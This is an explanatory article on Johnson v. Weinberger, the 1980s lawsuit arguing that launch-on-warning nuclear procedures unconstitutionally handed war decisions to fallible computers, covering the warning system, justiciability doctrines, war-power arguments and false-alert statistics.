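# Johnson v. Weinberger, the lawsuit against launching nuclear missiles on computer warning

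## What is launch on warning, and when will a US court hear a challenge to it?

*Johnson v. Weinberger* was a US federal lawsuit over the risk that a computer error could start a nuclear war. Clifford Johnson, a computer professional at Stanford University, filed it in February 1984 against Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Defense. Johnson objected to launch on warning, which means firing missiles in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. He argued that a standing capability to do this handed war decisions, which the Constitution gives to Congress and the President, to computers that make mistakes. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in the case in 1988.

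### Why missiles in silos create pressure to launch early

In the early 1980s the United States kept its long-range nuclear weapons on submarines, on bombers and on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. The Soviet Union was unlikely to be able to destroy the submarines at sea. Bombers could take off on a warning and turn back if it proved false. ICBMs could not be called back after launch, so on a warning the United States would have to choose between launching them irreversibly and leaving them in fixed silos that Soviet warheads could hit.

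This mattered less while Soviet warheads were too inaccurate to threaten a silo built to resist blast, but by 1980 their accuracy had improved. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a policy paper on missile basing, reproduces a statement by Harold Brown, Weinberger's predecessor, who warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to put most of the silos at risk with a fairly small part of its ICBM force. In *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a study for Congress, Medalia (1981) reported a common belief that a Soviet first strike could already destroy perhaps 90 percent of US ICBMs, or would be able to within a few years.

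A simple example shows how such a figure is calculated. Some attacking missiles fail on the way, so an attacker would aim two warheads from different missiles at each silo. If, to use invented round numbers, a missile works eight times in ten and a warhead that arrives destroys its silo nine times in ten, one warhead succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Both fail with probability 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, so the silo has a 92 percent chance of being destroyed. The result depends heavily on accuracy. In Medalia's calculations for a 500-kiloton weapon, the chance of destroying a silo drops steeply once the typical miss distance passes a certain point.

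Those who doubted the threat pointed out that neither side had flown its missiles over the North Pole, where unmeasured variations in gravity might push them off course, and that the first explosions would disable or deflect warheads arriving just after them. They added that thousands of warheads would have to arrive on a precise schedule in an attack nobody could rehearse. Defense officials answered that twenty years of measurements had dealt with most of the accuracy problem. They also argued that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could destroy, whether or not they were right. That is a reasonable position for a planner, but it leaves open how much danger the silos were in.

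Launch on warning was a cheap way to keep ICBMs from being destroyed in their silos. If the missiles were launched within the half hour or so that a Soviet ICBM needed to arrive, the attack would hit empty silos, and a Soviet planner who expected this would have little reason to attack. Supporters also argued that a country able to launch in time had no need to strike first, so the capability should reassure its adversary. Medalia also gave the arguments against it. The Soviet Union might feel compelled to adopt the same practice, leaving both forces ready to fire on a false warning, or it might learn to blind the sensors before attacking. A President would also have to decide under extreme time pressure whether to launch, perhaps without knowing which targets the attacker had spared.

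Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the government. William Odom, an Army officer on President Jimmy Carter's national security staff, wrote in a 1979 memorandum that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and that the planned response would mostly hit Soviet silos that were already empty. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that obtains and publishes declassified records, found no sign that the memorandum went beyond his superior.

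The older alternative was to "ride out" the attack, which meant waiting until the warheads hit, finding out what had happened, and retaliating with whatever weapons survived. Medalia described this as the policy for which the United States designed its forces. It gives a President time and removes most of the danger from a false warning, because no explosions would follow one. However, a real attack may destroy many of the ICBMs before they can be launched.

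The term "launch under attack" is harder to define because people used it differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, defined it in their dictionary as a launch after warning of a nuclear attack and "prior to first impact". The National Security Archive reports that they defined launch on warning identically during the Cold War. Others meant something more cautious. In 1975, analysts at the research organisation RAND wanted better information than satellites could give before any launch, and asked whether that information should include confirmed explosions on US soil. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs, used "launch under attack" for a launch that commanders delayed until they had confirmation. Where the two terms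 differ at all, they differ in the evidence required. An official could therefore deny a policy of launch on warning and affirm an option to launch under attack while meaning the same launch.

The government kept its position deliberately vague. Planners added a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979, at first for ICBMs alone. In National Security Decision Directive 13, Reagan then ordered that the United States not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it would do. The directive stayed largely out of public view until a declassification panel released it in 2018. This deliberate uncertainty helps to explain why Johnson's 1984 complaint challenged the launch-on-warning *capability*, which he abbreviated as LOWC, rather than a declared policy.

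### How a warning travelled from a sensor to a launch crew

Two public documents from the period describe the chain in detail: *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), and *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a Congressional Budget Office study by Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981).

The first sign of an attack would normally come from one of three satellites, each about 21,000 nautical miles up and fixed over one point on the Earth. Their infrared sensors detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compared it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. Engineers could have made the sensors less sensitive, but that would have increased the risk of missing a real launch.

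Ground radars provided a second check some minutes later. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, scanned for ICBMs. Two newer PAVE PAWS radars, in Massachusetts and California, scanned for submarine-launched missiles, and another radar in North Dakota could track ICBMs near the end of their flight. Before the satellites, radar gave about fifteen minutes' warning of an attack, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites increased the warning time for an ICBM attack to nearly thirty minutes.

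A radar tracks a solid object and a satellite detects heat, so the same thing should seldom cause false readings in both at once. The Pentagon called this principle "dual phenomenology". Hamre and colleagues wrote that the Defense Department required data from two different parts of the system to detect and confirm an attack. In *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Richard Cammarota described a looser rule, under which no significant action would follow until a second source had verified the sighting, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". He did not explain the exception, but it seems to cover a mass launch that only the satellites had detected so far.

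The data went to four command posts. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assessed missile warnings from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that center's backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. Satellite and PAVE PAWS data reached all four directly. All other data went only to NORAD, where computers analysed it and separate communications equipment turned the results into messages for the other posts. An officer at SAC could therefore check a submarine attack shown on NORAD's display against the raw sensor feed, but had only NORAD's version of a track from the radars in Greenland or Alaska.

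When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the command posts began a series of conference calls. Hart and Goldwater described three kinds.

- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at the command posts evaluated the sensor data together. These calls were routine, running at about four a day in 1979, and each one ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.
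- **Threat assessment conference.** If the commander thought a threat possible, more senior people joined, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order first steps to protect the forces, for example by getting aircraft ready to leave.
- **Missile attack conference.** If the threat persisted, this call brought in all the senior officials, including the President. Nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported in October 1980.

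The middle stage was used in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired several missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. One missile's possible landing zone included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House staff record from the National Security Archive, the Pentagon center convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 in the evening. In the same minute, the President's emergency command aircraft began to roll. The sensors had correctly detected real launches. The conference ended five minutes later, once officers had established that the missiles were harmless and were coming down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

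If a warning had passed all three stages, officers would have briefed the President and the Secretary of Defense on the attack and the possible responses. Hamre and colleagues wrote that only the President could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The order would go out as an emergency action message, a short coded text in a rigid format. The code allowed the officers who controlled the weapons to verify the sender's authority. The launch crews' job was to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out the message. They had no part in assessing the attack, and the forces stood ready to execute any message that met the specifications.

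The rule that only the President could decide may have had exceptions. The National Security Archive, drawing on Blair, refers to "pre-delegation instructions", which gave top commanders advance authority to act in some circumstances after an attack was confirmed. Even so, the official descriptions put people at every stage between the computers and the launch. Johnson and the government disagreed sharply on the factual question of how much those people could really judge in the few minutes available.

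### What a plaintiff must get past

The Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", so a disagreement about nuclear policy, however serious, does not automatically qualify. Judges have based several rules on those words. Lawyers call a dispute justiciable if it is suitable for a court to decide.

A plaintiff can ask for a court order or a declaratory judgment. An order telling the Secretary of Defense how to operate missiles would be about the most intrusive that a judge could issue. A declaratory judgment is milder because it states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to do or stop doing anything. For example, a manufacturer whose rival threatens a patent suit can ask a court to declare that its product does not infringe, instead of waiting to be sued. Congress gave federal courts this power in 1934, but only for actual controversies. A plaintiff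 who asks for a declaration about nuclear weapons spares the judge from commanding the armed forces, but must still meet every other legal requirement.

Standing is usually the first of these. The plaintiff has to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A farmer whose well was poisoned by a factory has standing to sue it, but a reader in another state who is appalled by the news does not. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of military reservists lacked standing to challenge members of Congress holding commissions in the reserves, because the group's only claimed injury was to an interest in constitutional government that every citizen shared.

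Accidental nuclear war is hard to fit into this scheme. Death in one would clearly be a concrete injury, and it would still be personal even if the plaintiff's neighbours died too. But until a war happens, the plaintiff faces only a risk, which nobody can measure well and which practically everyone in the country shares. The remedy is also a problem, because a judge may doubt that a declaration would make the missiles any safer.

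Then there is the political question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide some issues because they belong to Congress or the President, or because no legal standard can settle them. The usual statement of it comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case about Tennessee's badly outdated legislative districts. The Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, any one of which can be enough if it is inseparable from the case:

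1. The text of the Constitution commits the issue to Congress or the President.
2. Judges have no workable legal standard for resolving it.
3. A court could not decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind that clearly does not belong to judges.
4. A court could not decide it independently without showing a lack of respect for another branch of government.
5. There is an unusual need to follow, without question, a political decision that officials have already made.
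6. Different branches might cause embarrassment by giving different answers to the same question.

In *Baker* itself the Court found none of these and let the case go ahead.

A much older case, unrelated to nuclear weapons, shows how the political question doctrine can work. In 1842 two rival governments each claimed to be the lawful government of Rhode Island. Militiamen serving one of them broke into the house of Martin Luther, who supported the other, and he sued for trespass. The outcome depended on which government was lawful. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849) the Supreme Court declined to decide that question. It held that Congress and the President had the right to decide which government to recognise, and that judges had to accept their decision. It then ruled for the militiamen. The doctrine prevented the judges from deciding one issue but let them decide the rest of the case. Many lower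 courts have treated it as a reason to dismiss the whole suit, and lawyers still argue over whether it should ever go that far.

That happened in another nuclear case early in Johnson's lawsuit. A group of women, joined by two members of the US Congress, sued Reagan and Weinberger over the deployment of American cruise missiles at an air base in Britain. The trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of a workable legal standard, the second sign on the *Baker* list. In the Second Circuit's *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), three appeal judges upheld the dismissal in an opinion of a few paragraphs. They did not fault the trial judge's reasoning but thought two other grounds were clearer for the women's claims: the Constitution gave the issue to other branches, and the relief the women wanted required a policy decision first. The claims of the two members of Congress failed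 because they were not yet ripe, meaning that the dispute had not developed far enough for a court to decide it. The judges left open whether those two had standing.

The same grounds can apply to a suit about launch on warning, depending on how a judge reads it. Whether the practice makes the country safer is a policy question, so a court would probably dismiss a suit about that under the third sign. Deciding whether the Constitution lets anyone other than Congress or the President start a war seems much more like a judge's normal work. Johnson had to persuade the courts that his suit raised this constitutional question.

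The government can raise all of these objections at the start of the case, in a motion to dismiss. To rule on one, the judge ordinarily assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the case could still go forward. The judge need not accept legal conclusions, such as a statement that a practice is unconstitutional. If the government disputes the court's jurisdiction, the judge may also look at evidence from outside the complaint, but often doesn't need to because the objection would hold whatever the evidence showed. For example, a judge could assume that a faulty computer might launch a missile and still dismiss the suit as a political question or for lack of standing. The court would then have heard no testimony about the computers and made no finding on whether the plaintiff was right about them.

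## What did Clifford Johnson claim, and how strong was his constitutional argument?

Clifford Johnson, a Londoner, posted an account of his lawsuit on Stanford's electronic bulletin boards in August 1985, under the title "Can a computer declare war?". RISKS Forum's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an early email digest about computer failures, reprinted his summary and the text of his main claim. Johnson said he sued because cruise missiles were deployed in his home town. The first had arrived in November 1983 at Greenham Common, an air base some fifty miles west of London. The Greenham women sued to stop that deployment, but Johnson challenged the procedures for launching missiles on a warning. He filed his complaint without a lawyer on 29 February 1984.

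Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) advised Johnson and endorsed the suit. Its chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, had already prepared a paper on computer unreliability and nuclear war for an October 1983 symposium on the medical effects of nuclear war.

Computer scientists disagreed about how much authority they had on such questions. The same issue of the digest contains an exchange from Stanford about the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, complained that colleagues who called the software impossible were claiming authority they did not have. Peter Karp defended CPSR's approach. He wrote that no theory could prove such a program correct or prove the task impossible, so the sensible course was to ask people who had built and debugged large systems how likely it was to work. Karp's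 answer supports part of Johnson's case, because experience with large systems is good evidence that a warning computer will sometimes fail in unforeseen ways, though it is much weaker evidence about how quickly a general would notice the failure.

Johnson had a second suit under way by early 1987, and in May 1989 he filed another, against the Strategic Air Command's chain of command down to the launch crews. He described it in the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* (1989). He alleged that the crews' standing orders to launch as soon as they received a valid coded message were reckless, because a mistaken computer prompt might cause a launch. CPSR's board endorsed that suit too.

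### The complaint, paragraph by paragraph

In 1984, Johnson set out his main claim in seven short numbered paragraphs. In the first, he invoked Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article II, which makes the President Commander in Chief of the armed forces.

In the second paragraph he defined launch-on-warning capability, or LOWC, as any set of procedures under which the United States might respond to an electronically generated warning by launching "non-recoverable" nuclear missiles in retaliation, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

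The definition leaves out bombers, which can turn back. Claudia Brisson, Johnson's lawyer on appeal, explained other limits at a July 1985 hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). She told the judges that actual hostilities meant actual fighting, whether with guns or nuclear warheads, and that the claim would not apply once a war had begun. It also did not cover interceptors built to destroy incoming missiles.

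In other ways the definition is broad. Because it refers to procedures, Johnson did not have to show that anyone had built an automatic launching machine or announced a policy of using one. Even a launch that the President personally ordered after considering a warning for fifteen minutes would count, if sensor readings were the only evidence of an attack and fell short of conclusive confirmation. So would most launches "under attack", as the Joint Chiefs used the term.

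Two phrases in the definition leave room for argument. If a satellite and a radar had both detected the same missiles, a government lawyer could argue that together they had conclusively confirmed an attack, so the launch would fall outside the definition. "Non-recoverable" is also ambiguous. Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, had proposed launching about fifty missiles unarmed when satellites detected a massive attack, and arming them in flight by coded command. Those missiles could not be called back, but they would stay unarmed unless the command was sent. The computer scientist Borning (1987) objected in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that Soviet commanders might see fifty missiles approaching and retaliate anyway.

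Johnson's third paragraph alleged that officials presumed LOWC to be constitutional in peacetime, and that its use was "openly threatened and certainly possible". He had good grounds for this. In May 1983 Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified to a Senate committee about the MX, a new ICBM that the administration wanted to put in existing silos. As Borning recounts, they said repeatedly that a Soviet first strike would endanger these missiles only if the United States rode out the attack, and Vessey added that the Soviets had no assurance that it would. When senators pressed them, both men refused to say whether the country was moving towards launch under attack. Officials who stay vague to worry Soviet planners are still making a threat. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command had testified more plainly that launch on warning was an option the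 United States had and must keep. It was less certain whether working procedures existed in 1984, and one of the appeal judges questioned Brisson about this.

The most important facts are in paragraphs four and five. Johnson alleged that the response time was "so short as to preclude the intercession of competent judgment" by the President or his agents. By including the agents, he ruled out the reply that a general could decide if the President had no time. Because he wrote "competent," he had to show only that the people at the command posts could not judge properly in the minutes they had, not that the posts would be empty or that nobody would speak.

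He also alleged that the "essentially autonomous character" of LOWC created a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war through computer-related error, and attached the Hart-Goldwater report on false alerts. Many opponents of launch on warning stressed that it could fail technically. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, a 1981 article in an activist magazine, treated this as only part of the problem because political forces were also involved. Johnson turned the technical objection into a legal one.

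In paragraph six, Johnson wrote that the probability of an accident substantially surrendered both Congress's power to declare war and the President's ability to command, which made LOWC "doubly repugnant to the Constitution". In paragraph seven, he alleged that the threat to use it gravely endangered his own life and property, an allegation he needed for standing. He then asked the court to declare peacetime LOWC unconstitutional.

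Paragraph six is the weak point of the complaint because it bases the constitutional violation on the probability of an error. Many things make accidental war more likely, including poorly trained officers and naval patrols near a hostile coast, but nobody thinks that each of them transfers the power to declare war. This reasoning would also make a warning system's constitutionality depend on how often it fails, with no obvious place to draw the line between one failure in fifty years and one in fifty thousand.

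Brisson gave the judges a better version of the argument when she said that the executive was "delegating his power to a computer" and so losing the ability to exercise discretion. On this version, the delegation itself is the violation, even if the computer never makes a mistake. Similarly, a judge who let a clerk decide all her cases would be failing in her duty even if every decision were right. The risk of error still matters because it explains why anyone should care who decides, and because Johnson based his standing on it.

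### The count under the United Nations Charter

Johnson added a second count based on Article 2 of the UN Charter, which obliges members to settle their disputes peacefully, without endangering international peace, security or justice. The United States had ratified the Charter in 1945, and the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. He seems to have argued that a country breaks this duty if it stands ready in peacetime to launch missiles on an unconfirmed warning.

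This count was much weaker than the first. American judges apply some treaties directly, but treat others as promises between governments that Congress must turn into domestic law before anyone can sue on them. In 1952 the Supreme Court of California put the Charter's human rights articles in the second group, and the duty to settle disputes peacefully is at least as general. That duty also concerns how countries deal with their disputes, and keeping missiles ready to deter an attack is not obviously a way of settling one. The Charter also preserves a right of self-defence against armed attack. A launch on a false alarm would be much harder to defend under the Charter, but none had happened. Brisson did not mention the count at the 1985 hearing.

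### Congress's power and the President's command

The constitutional count combines two arguments. The one based on Article I runs as follows:

1. Only Congress may take the United States from peace into war.
2. Firing nuclear missiles at a country with which the United States is at peace would begin a war.
3. The executive keeps procedures under which this could happen on a sensor warning, before anyone has confirmed that fighting has begun.
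4. Congress has not approved those procedures, and could not meet in the minutes available.
5. Therefore the executive has taken over a decision that belongs to Congress.

Johnson did not need Congress to declare war formally. John Penrose, the government's lawyer, told the appeal judges that nobody seriously expected Congress to debate and pass a formal declaration before a nuclear war, and he was surely right. But formal declarations were rare. Fisher (1999), in *Judicial Rulings on the War Power*, a survey written for Congress, notes that the country had declared only five wars. In 1800 and 1801, in cases about an undeclared naval conflict with France, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could authorise limited fighting by statute. Congress could likewise have passed a law years ahead, setting out when a President might launch missiles on a warning.

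The step from the third premise to the conclusion is harder to justify, because owning the means to start a war is different from deciding to start one. One of the judges supplied the missing reasoning when he restated Johnson's theory for Penrose. He said that if the system can fire without a further human decision, putting it into service is already a decision to fight if the conditions for firing arise. Similarly, a farmer who rigs a shotgun to his barn door has decided to shoot whoever opens it, without knowing who, if anyone, that will be.

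The argument based on Article II concerns the President:

1. The Constitution makes the President Commander in Chief.
2. Command includes judging, when the moment comes, whether to use force.
3. LOWC leaves no time for competent judgment by the President or anyone acting for him, so the computers' output in effect settles the matter.
4. Therefore LOWC takes away a power that the President must keep.

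If Congress approved LOWC, the first argument would fail, because Congress would have used its own power. Brisson conceded this but told the judges that the Commander in Chief objection would survive. Congress's authority over war does not give it the right to give away the President's authority over the armed forces.

The concession made Johnson's claim more ambitious than it first appears, because if he was right about Article II, no statute could make LOWC lawful. Only a constitutional amendment, or changing the procedures to give people time to think, could do that. A judge would hesitate to rule that Congress and the president could not adopt a method of defence even if they agreed on it.

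Congress had passed a law letting the President call out the state militias in case of invasion or imminent danger of invasion. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the President alone decided whether the emergency had arisen, and that his decision bound everyone else. The case suggests that Congress can authorise force in advance, on a condition that calls for a person's judgment. A law directing the Air Force to launch whenever a computer counted two hundred incoming missiles would go well beyond that.

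Johnson's two arguments also fit together awkwardly, because the first implies that the President has too much power and the second that he has too little. Both are strongest if nobody really decides whether to launch, since Congress and the President have then each lost power over the decision. If the President does make a real decision after the warning, the Article II argument fails, and the other argument depends on whether he was entitled to decide alone.

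### The power to repel a sudden attack

In some circumstances the President can clearly use military force without Congress's approval. An early draft of the Constitution gave Congress the power to "make" war. As Fisher recounts, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed changing the word to "declare" so that the President could repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress to meet. Roger Sherman, another delegate, thought the executive should be able "to repel and not to commence war". Early Presidents roughly followed this distinction. In 1801 Thomas Jefferson sent warships to protect American shipping from the Barbary powers of North Africa, and told Congress that he could not go beyond defence without its approval.

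The Supreme Court confirmed the power in the *Prize Cases* (1863), when it upheld President Lincoln's blockade of the rebel states, which he had ordered while Congress was in recess. The Court held that a President may not initiate a war but must resist an attack on the country at once, without special authority from Congress.

The history poses a serious difficulty for the Article I argument, because nothing in it suggests that a President must wait for an attack to land. When an appeal judge described a fleet of foreign bombers approaching in around 1940, Penrose answered that the President could send up interceptors, and even strike the bombers' home airfield, without calling Congress. Most lawyers would agree. The framers did not draw the line at confirmed hostilities, as Johnson did. If Soviet missiles really were on their way, it is hard to see why the Constitution should require a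 President to wait for them to explode.

A false alarm is different because there is no attack to repel. If the United States launches missiles in response, it commences a war, which Sherman said the executive should not be able to do. A federal court drew the same distinction in 1806, when it tried a colonel for joining a military expedition against Spain. The court contrasted responding to an actual invasion with going to war against a nation at peace, and said only Congress could turn peace into war.

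The government has a fair reply. The law often excuses people who defend themselves on a reasonable but mistaken belief, and *Martin v. Mott* treated a President's judgment about an emergency as final, although Fisher stresses that the case rested on authority Congress had expressly given him. A President who studied convincing evidence of an attack and ordered a launch might therefore have acted within his powers, however terrible the result. Johnson needed his allegation about time to defeat this reply. A court should respect a President's mistaken belief because he is the person entitled to form one, but that reason doesn't apply if the procedures leave no time for him or his officers to form a belief.

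A mistaken launch also differs from most mistakes in defence because nobody can undo it. The alert that followed the Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands in 1980 ended within minutes and did no harm, and interceptors sent up on a false report of bombers can land again. The word "non-recoverable" in Johnson's definition helps his legal argument most on this point, because the case for letting a President act quickly on poor information is much stronger when he can later change his mind.

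Another possible argument, that launching ICBMs does not repel anything because it stops none of the warheads already in flight, is too simple. It would explain why Brisson exempted interceptors, and it fits Jefferson's narrow idea of defence. But the United States had no working defence against a missile attack in 1984, so retaliation was the only force it could threaten in return. In the *Prize Cases*, the Court also spoke of resisting "force by force", which is broader than intercepting incoming weapons.

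In the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress stated that a President may send forces into hostilities only under a declaration of war, under specific statutory authority, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. The text refers to an attack, not to a warning of one, which helps Johnson a little. But many lawyers read that passage as Congress's opinion and not as binding on the President.

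This suggests that Johnson asked for too much. The same procedures would handle true and false warnings, and the officers following them could not be sure which kind they had. A declaration against the whole capability would therefore rule out some launches that a President could lawfully order, and judges are usually reluctant to condemn an arrangement that has lawful uses. Johnson could have claimed more narrowly that the Constitution forbids a launch unless an authorised person has genuinely judged the attack to be real. That claim would have been easier to defend, but the government could have answered that its procedures already required such a judgment.

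### Orders given in advance

Another defence of LOWC is that the President had already made the decision. Commanders routinely make decisions in advance. A general who orders a sentry to fire on anyone who crosses a fence at night is still considered to be in command. A President who approves launch procedures in peacetime could likewise say that he exercised his command by approving them and remains free to cancel them.

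Johnson's best answer is that advance orders can settle policy but not facts. A President can decide on Monday that the United States will launch if the Soviet Union attacks, but somebody still has to judge on Thursday whether it is attacking. If the only thing available in time is a computer's reading, then the President never made the most important part of the decision.

This defence against the Article II argument also exposes the President to the one based on Article I. If he decided in peacetime that missiles would be launched on a certain kind of warning, he made a conditional decision for war without Congress. He could answer that he had ordered only the repelling of attacks, but someone must still tell a real attack from a false one. The government can meet both arguments most easily if a President judges the particular warning at the time.

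In his second suit, Johnson changed this part of the claim. Borning reports that he now accused the Secretary of Defense of unlawfully delegating the President's powers to subordinates, because the President would have too little time to decide. He also repeated the charge that LOWC usurped the power of Congress. The new version is easier to reconcile with official accounts in which officers assess every warning. It drops the more striking idea that a computer would declare war and raises the more ordinary question of how far a President may let generals act for him.

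### Whether Congress approved by paying for it

Penrose also argued that if the military was acquiring a launch-on-warning capability, Congress must have approved it, because it was paying for the research and equipment. One judge replied that appropriating money is not approval, but the case law did not all support that view.

During the Vietnam War, soldiers and others sued on the ground that Congress had never declared war, and the government pointed to the money Congress had voted for it. In the decisions that Fisher collects, judges at first accepted the government's argument. A trial judge in New York heard a political scientist testify that appropriations bills do not contain major declarations of policy, but he was not persuaded. He wrote that some members of Congress had "talked like doves before voting with the hawks", and that this did not make the President's conduct unconstitutional.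 The Second Circuit later held, in 1971, that Congress had ratified the war by extending the draft and appropriating billions of dollars.

Opinion shifted in 1973, when two appeal judges in Washington called this reasoning unsound, although one of them had previously accepted it. They pointed out that a member of Congress who opposed the war might still vote to fund it so as not to abandon soldiers already in danger. That same year, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, which says that nobody may infer authority to send forces into hostilities from an appropriation unless the act specifically grants that authority and states that it is meant to do so.

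For launch on warning, the funding argument has an extra weakness. Everyone knew what the Vietnam money was for, but warning satellites and radars have several uses. They also give bombers time to leave their bases, whether or not anyone intends to launch ICBMs. A vote to pay for a radar is therefore poor evidence that Congress approved firing missiles on its readings. Weinberger and Vessey had also refused to tell senators on the appropriations committee whether the country was moving towards launch under attack, which makes it hard to argue that Congress approved such a plan by funding it.

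Congress's inaction gave the government's position some support. No troops were under fire in 1984, so members of Congress who disliked launch on warning could have attached conditions to funding without abandoning soldiers in combat. They had heard enough public testimony to know that the option existed, but they did not restrict it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1952 opinion that where the President and Congress share authority, inertia or indifference in Congress may invite the President to act independently. A judge could reasonably apply that description to the early 1980s. Even then, Congress's acceptance would answer only the Article I argument.

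### The debate over who may order nuclear weapons to be used

Lawyers and arms control specialists in the 1980s argued more about the related question of whether a President alone could order the *first* use of nuclear weapons. American strategy allowed for first use if a Soviet army using only conventional weapons was overrunning Western Europe. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) took up the question again decades later.

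Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted to take this sole authority away. Stone (1984), in *First Use by Only One Decision Maker*, argued that no single person needed the power to start using nuclear weapons in a conventional war, and that the President could and should have to deal with Congress first. He thought people who disagreed about whether first use was ever justified could still agree on that. The 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion piece *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First* went further and called presidential first use unconstitutional. It argued that the framers gave the decision to a large assembly partly because an assembly is slow. Hundreds of representatives have to argue in public before they commit the country, which restrains anyone who claims an emergency.

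Supporters of this view proposed a law that would ban first use unless a committee of Congress lifted the ban. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) reported on a conference at which two law professors disagreed about whether the law would be constitutional. Allan Ides thought it would be. John Norton Moore doubted that Congress could impose even the ban, unless some rule of international law strengthened its authority to do so. He thought the committee's role unconstitutional, and objected that the scheme interfered with the Commander in Chief's operational authority over weapons already in his charge. Recent law supported Moore, at least on the committee's role. In 1983 the Supreme Court had struck down a provision that let one house of Congress overrule the executive, holding that Congress must act through both houses and present its decision to the President.

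A President who launches on warning, unlike one who deliberately orders first use, believes that the enemy has already used nuclear weapons. If the warning is false, the result is a first use that nobody intended, so the debate over first use bears on Johnson's case. If a President needs Congress's consent to use nuclear weapons first on purpose, it is difficult to see why he should be free to maintain procedures that carry a substantial risk of doing it by accident.

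The reformers' remedy would not have helped Johnson much. In a conventional war in Europe, a committee might well have had time to meet before anyone proposed using a nuclear weapon, but a warning of ICBMs left half an hour at most. Moore's position would have damaged the Article I argument, since launch procedures would look like part of the President's operational authority. But it would have strengthened the Article II argument, because the more completely that authority belongs to the President, the harder it is to justify letting a computer exercise it, even with Congress's approval.

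## What did the false alerts show about the risk of accidental war?

Johnson's evidence for a substantial probability of accidental war was the report on false alerts by Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican from Arizona. On 20 June 1980, John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had asked them to investigate after two false alerts that month sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

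Hart and Goldwater reported in October. Hart had visited the command posts at the Pentagon and in Colorado, and committee staff had gone to SAC's headquarters and interviewed defense officials, so most of their information came from the organisations whose failures they were investigating. The facts that embarrassed those organisations are probably the most reliable part of the report.

### What the figure of 3,703 counts

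The senators counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences, which were calls among duty officers, in 1979 and another 2,159 from January through June 1980, for a total of 3,703. The rate rose from 4.2 a day in 1979 to 11.9 a day in the first half of 1980, and the senators did not explain the increase. NORAD had recently brought new computers into use and was still testing a new radar in California, so changes to the equipment may account for some of the extra calls.

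According to the transcript of the 1985 Ninth Circuit hearing, Claudia Brisson told the judges that the report described "thousands of false alerts" a year, and she read out the passage that counted 3,703 conference calls in eighteen months. That is about 2,470 a year, so "thousands" was fair, but "false alerts" was the wrong name for them. In that passage, Hart and Goldwater wrote that every call was held either because the sensors had picked up a real physical event, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket motor, or because somebody had changed the sensors' position or configuration. After such a change, officers held a call because it might produce odd readings, whether or not it did. The report gave no separate totals, so nobody could tell from it how many of the 3,703 calls began with a misleading signal.

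The count also leaves out computer errors, which matters more in a lawsuit about computers. Hart and Goldwater treated false data from a computer or communications device as an additional danger, in a sentence Brisson read aloud too, but they had hardly any figures for it. NORAD had kept no records of such errors before June 1980, and its spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year. That estimate, the only one for the kind of error Johnson was complaining about, was about a thousandth of the number his lawyer used. The judges did not pursue the statistic, and one interrupted her to ask about *Baker v. Carr*.

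The senators separately listed the display conferences that dealt with possible threats to North America, of which there were 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or about one every four days. Soviet test launches explain some of them. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told President Carter that test missiles generally flew in harmless directions and duty officers quickly dismissed them, but that a few lasted long enough or looked odd enough for SAC to take precautions.

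Officers moved up to a threat assessment conference only four times in those eighteen months, and never to a missile attack conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists 6 June 1980 as a fifth. That is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written on the day of the event, places it below that level.

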